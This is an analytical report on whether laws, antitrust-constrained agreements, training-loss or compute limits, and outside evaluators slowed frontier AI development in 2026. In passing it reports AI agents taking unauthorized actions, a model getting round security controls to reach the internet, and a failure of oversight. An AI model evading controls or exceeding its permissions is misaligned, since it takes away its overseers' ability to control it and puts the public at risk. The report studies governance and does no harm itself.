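The evidence that human oversight restrains agents is *weak*. Researchers have measured how often people approve and interrupt agents' actions, but not how much harm this prevents, and OpenAI's oversight failed at Hugging Face. The grade would rise to *partial* if a comparison showed that closely supervised agents cause fewer losses than less supervised agents doing similar work.

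The evidence that liability and customers' caution restrain agents is also weak. Courts, insurers and websites have started to set limits, but no one has measured whether these limits affect how much freedom companies give their agents. Insurers' records could provide such a measurement if businesses that supervised their agents more closely made fewer claims and paid lower premiums as a result.

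## Do law and agreed slowing restrain the race between developers?

A company can train its own agents to behave better, but it can't remove the pressure to release the next model before its rivals do. Law and agreed slowing are the main restraints on this race. By December 2026, most of the AI laws in force required developers to disclose risks, and few gave anyone the power to stop a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some training for safety reasons, but no published measure showed capability growing more slowly.

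### Why developers race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The two numbers in each cell show how good the outcome is for A and for B, in that order.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B would both rather slow down together than race together. But each gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get one point each instead of the three they would get by both slowing down. This is a collective-action problem, in which choices that are sensible for each party leave everyone worse off.

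Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless the company could be certain it would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the promise in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A law could change the choice by making racing cost more than the one point it gains. An agreement could also work without a law, because developers face the same choice again and again. Suppose each developer slows down only as long as the other does. A developer that cheats gains one point a month until its rival notices, and loses two points a month after that. Keeping the agreement pays if:

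p^k ≥ 1/3

If rivals notice cheating after one month, an agreement can hold only if the race has at least a 33% chance, each month, of continuing for another month. If they need six months, that chance has to be at least 83%. Quick detection therefore makes an agreement much easier to keep. A developer that expects the race to end soon has less to lose by cheating.

The real payoffs may differ from these assumed ones. If a developer fears an accident so much that racing alone is worth only two points, it does best to slow down whenever its rival does. Each developer then needs only reliable information that the other is slowing down, with no threat of a penalty. The heads of the leading companies talk as if this is their situation, but a company that hoped to race while its rivals slowed down would talk the same way.

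### What the laws require

The main laws on advanced models differ in whether they require a developer to disclose risks or allow someone to stop the model.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Can a regulator stop a model? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; secure the model; report incidents | Yes, within the EU market | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
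| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This comes close to a duty to stop, but each company largely sets its own standard for acceptable risk. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but an order that covers the European market would not prevent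 an American laboratory from using the model at home to build the next one.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it prohibits them from retaliating against whistleblowers. If a developer's own tests show that a model is dangerous, the law requires it to publish a summary of the results but does not require it to stop.

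SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic may still have to publish a framework because of its largest models, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model might not cover many of the most capable ones. Because the law measures models by their compute, better algorithms can let developers build more capable models without reaching its threshold.

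The fines also differ greatly in size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, equals about 11 days of sales, which a company would notice. But if being first with a new model brings in more than that, even the largest fine may not change the company's decision.

Disclosure duties can still help. If they reveal that a rival has stopped slowing down, they shorten the time that cheating goes unnoticed (k in the formula). They also give regulators something to enforce. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The commission can act against deceptive practices, so a company that publishes a safety promise and then breaks it takes a legal risk. Unfortunately, that risk might also lead companies to promise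 less.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The June 2026 order on access to models is voluntary, and so far the White House has only encouraged further steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Pacing would include a duty to stop. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), it would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

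### Pressure from Washington and rivalry with China

US federal policy has mostly worked against restraint. The White House doesn't want the country to lose its lead over China, and President Donald Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In 2025, politicians tried to block state regulation of AI without offering federal rules to replace it. Amodei opposed that attempt and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about advanced models but would accept a single national rule on matters such as content labelling.

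Congress may become more willing to act. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that legislators were begging the House Speaker to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Companies that expect a law have a reason to propose a milder one first.

Competition from China limits how long American companies can slow down. Amodei accepts that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese developers will overtake them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, one six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, and four to nine such delays would use up all of it.

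The lead may not shrink that fast. Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American ones, so if American progress slowed, theirs probably would too. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that American companies have made this copying harder and therefore worry less about China catching up. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on chip exports, which could preserve the lead and leave more time for safety work, but they might make China less willing to cooperate.

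Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Its AI rules mainly concern what chatbots output, and they don't limit how quickly a company can improve its models. In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It can help contain an accident, but it doesn't commit either country to slow down.

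According to ABC News, Amodei considers several levels of international agreement possible. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. Amodei compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

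One weakness of the comparison is that a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a new model. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic's own proposal for a pause depends on verification and on laboratories in several countries stopping together, so both the United States and China would have to take part. It also describes the proposal as part of Anthropic's wider effort to build a reputation for safety. Chinese officials who share that suspicion may see a call to slow down as a way to protect America's lead.

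### Rivals agree in public

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 asked only for the option to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, went further on 6 September, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

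Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September and set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits. Third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In the essay, Amodei also says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

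The heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

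These endorsements require little sacrifice. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal would look like an attempt to have rules written in their favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

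Karpf's objection applies most strongly to a limit that holds every developer at its current position, because the leader would stay ahead. It applies less to a delay that only the leader accepts, since that gives the others a chance to catch up. Anthropic's actions after the essay are therefore better evidence of its motives than the essay itself.

### Is an agreement legal?

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. In his essay, Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

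On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and they ask for an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no leaked documents. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew their plan might be illegal. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

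The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement. Several chief executives praising the same essay may not amount to one, particularly as none of them named a date, a limit or a model. The part of American competition law the plaintiffs rely on covers only agreements, so a company that delays its own model without consulting anyone faces much less legal risk.

If companies share only a vague intention to slow down, they are fairly safe legally but do little to slow the race. A precise limit with penalties for cheating would slow it more, but would also look more like a cartel. In the payoff table, the threat of triple damages lowers the value of slowing down together. EU law doesn't easily solve this problem either. Constantin reports that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its guidance on standards agreed between competitors gives special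 protection only to sustainability standards.

A law requiring every company to slow down would remove most of this problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. This is one reason law and agreed slowing work better together.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

An agreement also needs a number that everyone can check. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for the software that now checks a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

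At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI's models would pass through that range in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. A limit would have to be in place well before a model reached the range, because there would be little time to negotiate afterwards.

Davidmanheim objects that the companies' losses aren't comparable, because Anthropic cuts text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 1,200 for each. If one company cuts the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other cuts it into 2,000, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, and the second company seems much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also easily produce a shared set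 of test text.

The problems Kaplan raises are harder to fix. A limit on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, push developers towards more of it and be open to manipulation. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, explains that a company can shift its score by changing how it trains or tests a model. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

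Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how a company could manipulate the score. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave a Z in the test text a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite, and it would appear nowhere near the limit. An auditor would spot this trick at once. But a company might also change how it splits text into tokens, or train its models to do something other than predict the next token, and it could be unclear whether that was cheating.

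Larsen and colleagues also worry about *overhang*, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Suppose algorithms become six times as efficient during a year in which nobody may train a better model. A company that then broke the limit, or anyone who stole the algorithms, could apply the whole year's improvement in one training run.

They still support the proposal. A delay is worth having unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. But they think current pretrained models may already be good enough for a company to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. By Ivanov's figures, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect compared with the other brakes, if developers accepted the cap and did not find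 more ways around it.

### A limit on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting what companies do with their chips. Each company would record every job its chips run, sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the records. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without the limit and 20% with it, and most of the difference goes to serving customers.

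This would avoid some of the problems with loss, because reinforcement learning and experiments use chips too. It would also let companies keep earning money, which makes it easier to accept than a full stop.

The formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute gives a rough estimate of the effect. Going from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by about 70%. If research labour stayed the same, algorithmic progress would continue at about 58% of its former pace. But the AI systems that do research also run on these chips, so labour would fall as well. If it fell by the same 70%, progress would drop to 30% of its former pace.

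The effect would wear off unless the limit got tighter. If a company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, after 15 months 20% of it would equal 66% of the starting total.

Cheating is the main difficulty. A company could label capability research as safety research, since many experiments serve both purposes, or run it on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen don't think basic record-keeping would be reliable if a company tried to cheat, but they estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. They suggest publishing the figures first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements have more serious consequences.

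Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, and it expects the figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing. Later snapshots could show whether a slowdown was real, because a company that was slowing down should be spending a smaller share of its compute on capability research.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The commitment on evaluators has produced results. Anthropic has outside evaluators working inside the company, with badges and company laptops, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The White House has also recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

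Evaluators can find things that a company's public statements leave out, such as METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. But companies can limit what evaluators publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, though METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

Access of this kind doesn't slow progress by itself. METR had access to Anthropic while progress there was speeding up. But evaluators with access could tell rivals whether a company was keeping a promise, which would make an agreement easier to keep. They would need a specific limit to check, and the companies have not yet agreed on one.

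### Have developers slowed down?

Three delays in 2026 show that companies sometimes do hold back training.

| When | Company | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| After late July | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents involving its agents |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model got round security controls and reached the internet |
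| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no incident |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first delay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that they could return only once their teams met specified security standards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports the OpenAI delay.

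After an accident, a company has its own reasons to stop and repair its systems, whatever its rivals do. The first two delays are therefore weak evidence that anyone can restrain the race. Anthropic's second delay is better evidence, because the company says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing capabilities to work such as alignment.

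Anthropic did this nine months after saying that unilateral commitments made little sense, and the simple payoff table implies that it should not have. It may have thought its lead was large enough to give up six weeks. Another reason, according to Amodei, is that careful companies attract better staff. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, slowing down hurts a company less than the table assumes, at least if it recruits people who care about safety.

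Outsiders can't yet tell how much the delay slows Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent these weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question by comparing the delay with the company's earlier plans.

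Even a genuine delay of this kind lets most of the work continue. Anthropic postponed pretraining, but it can still do reinforcement learning on existing models and look for better algorithms. If capability grows about half as fast while pretraining is paused, as Ivanov's figures suggest, a six-week pause would delay progress by only about three weeks. The full six weeks would be about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei thinks could make a real difference.

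Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. If it trained such a model every three months and all its progress came from using the newest one, the wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15% and stretch a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 4.2. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. But unlike a single delay, this rule would slow growth for as long as it lasted.

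OpenAI has also proposed limits but has not set any. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. OpenAI published the piece on the day Anthropic announced its second delay.

No published capability trend has slowed since September. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell faster between April and November than in earlier years. These results are weak evidence of whether the recent delays are slowing progress, because developers trained most of the models before the delays began. The model that Anthropic postponed would not have been finished by now even without the delay.

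A delay this short may never show up in METR's time-horizon estimates, because its effect would be much smaller than their uncertainty. Records of how companies use their compute would show a slowdown much sooner.

The evidence that law restrains the race is *weak*. Laws have made developers publish more about their models, but the delays of 2026 came from the companies' own decisions, and nobody has measured an effect of any law on how fast capabilities grow. The grade would rise to *partial* if a regulator's order or a legal duty to stop made a leading developer hold back a model it would otherwise have trained or used.

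The evidence for agreed slowing is also *weak*. Individual companies have delayed training, and their chief executives have endorsed a slower pace, but the companies have not agreed on a limit. The grade would rise to *partial* if at least two rivals accepted the same limit, outside evaluators confirmed that they were keeping to it, and their models then improved more slowly. It would fall to *contradicted* if companies adopted a common limit and capabilities kept growing as fast as before.
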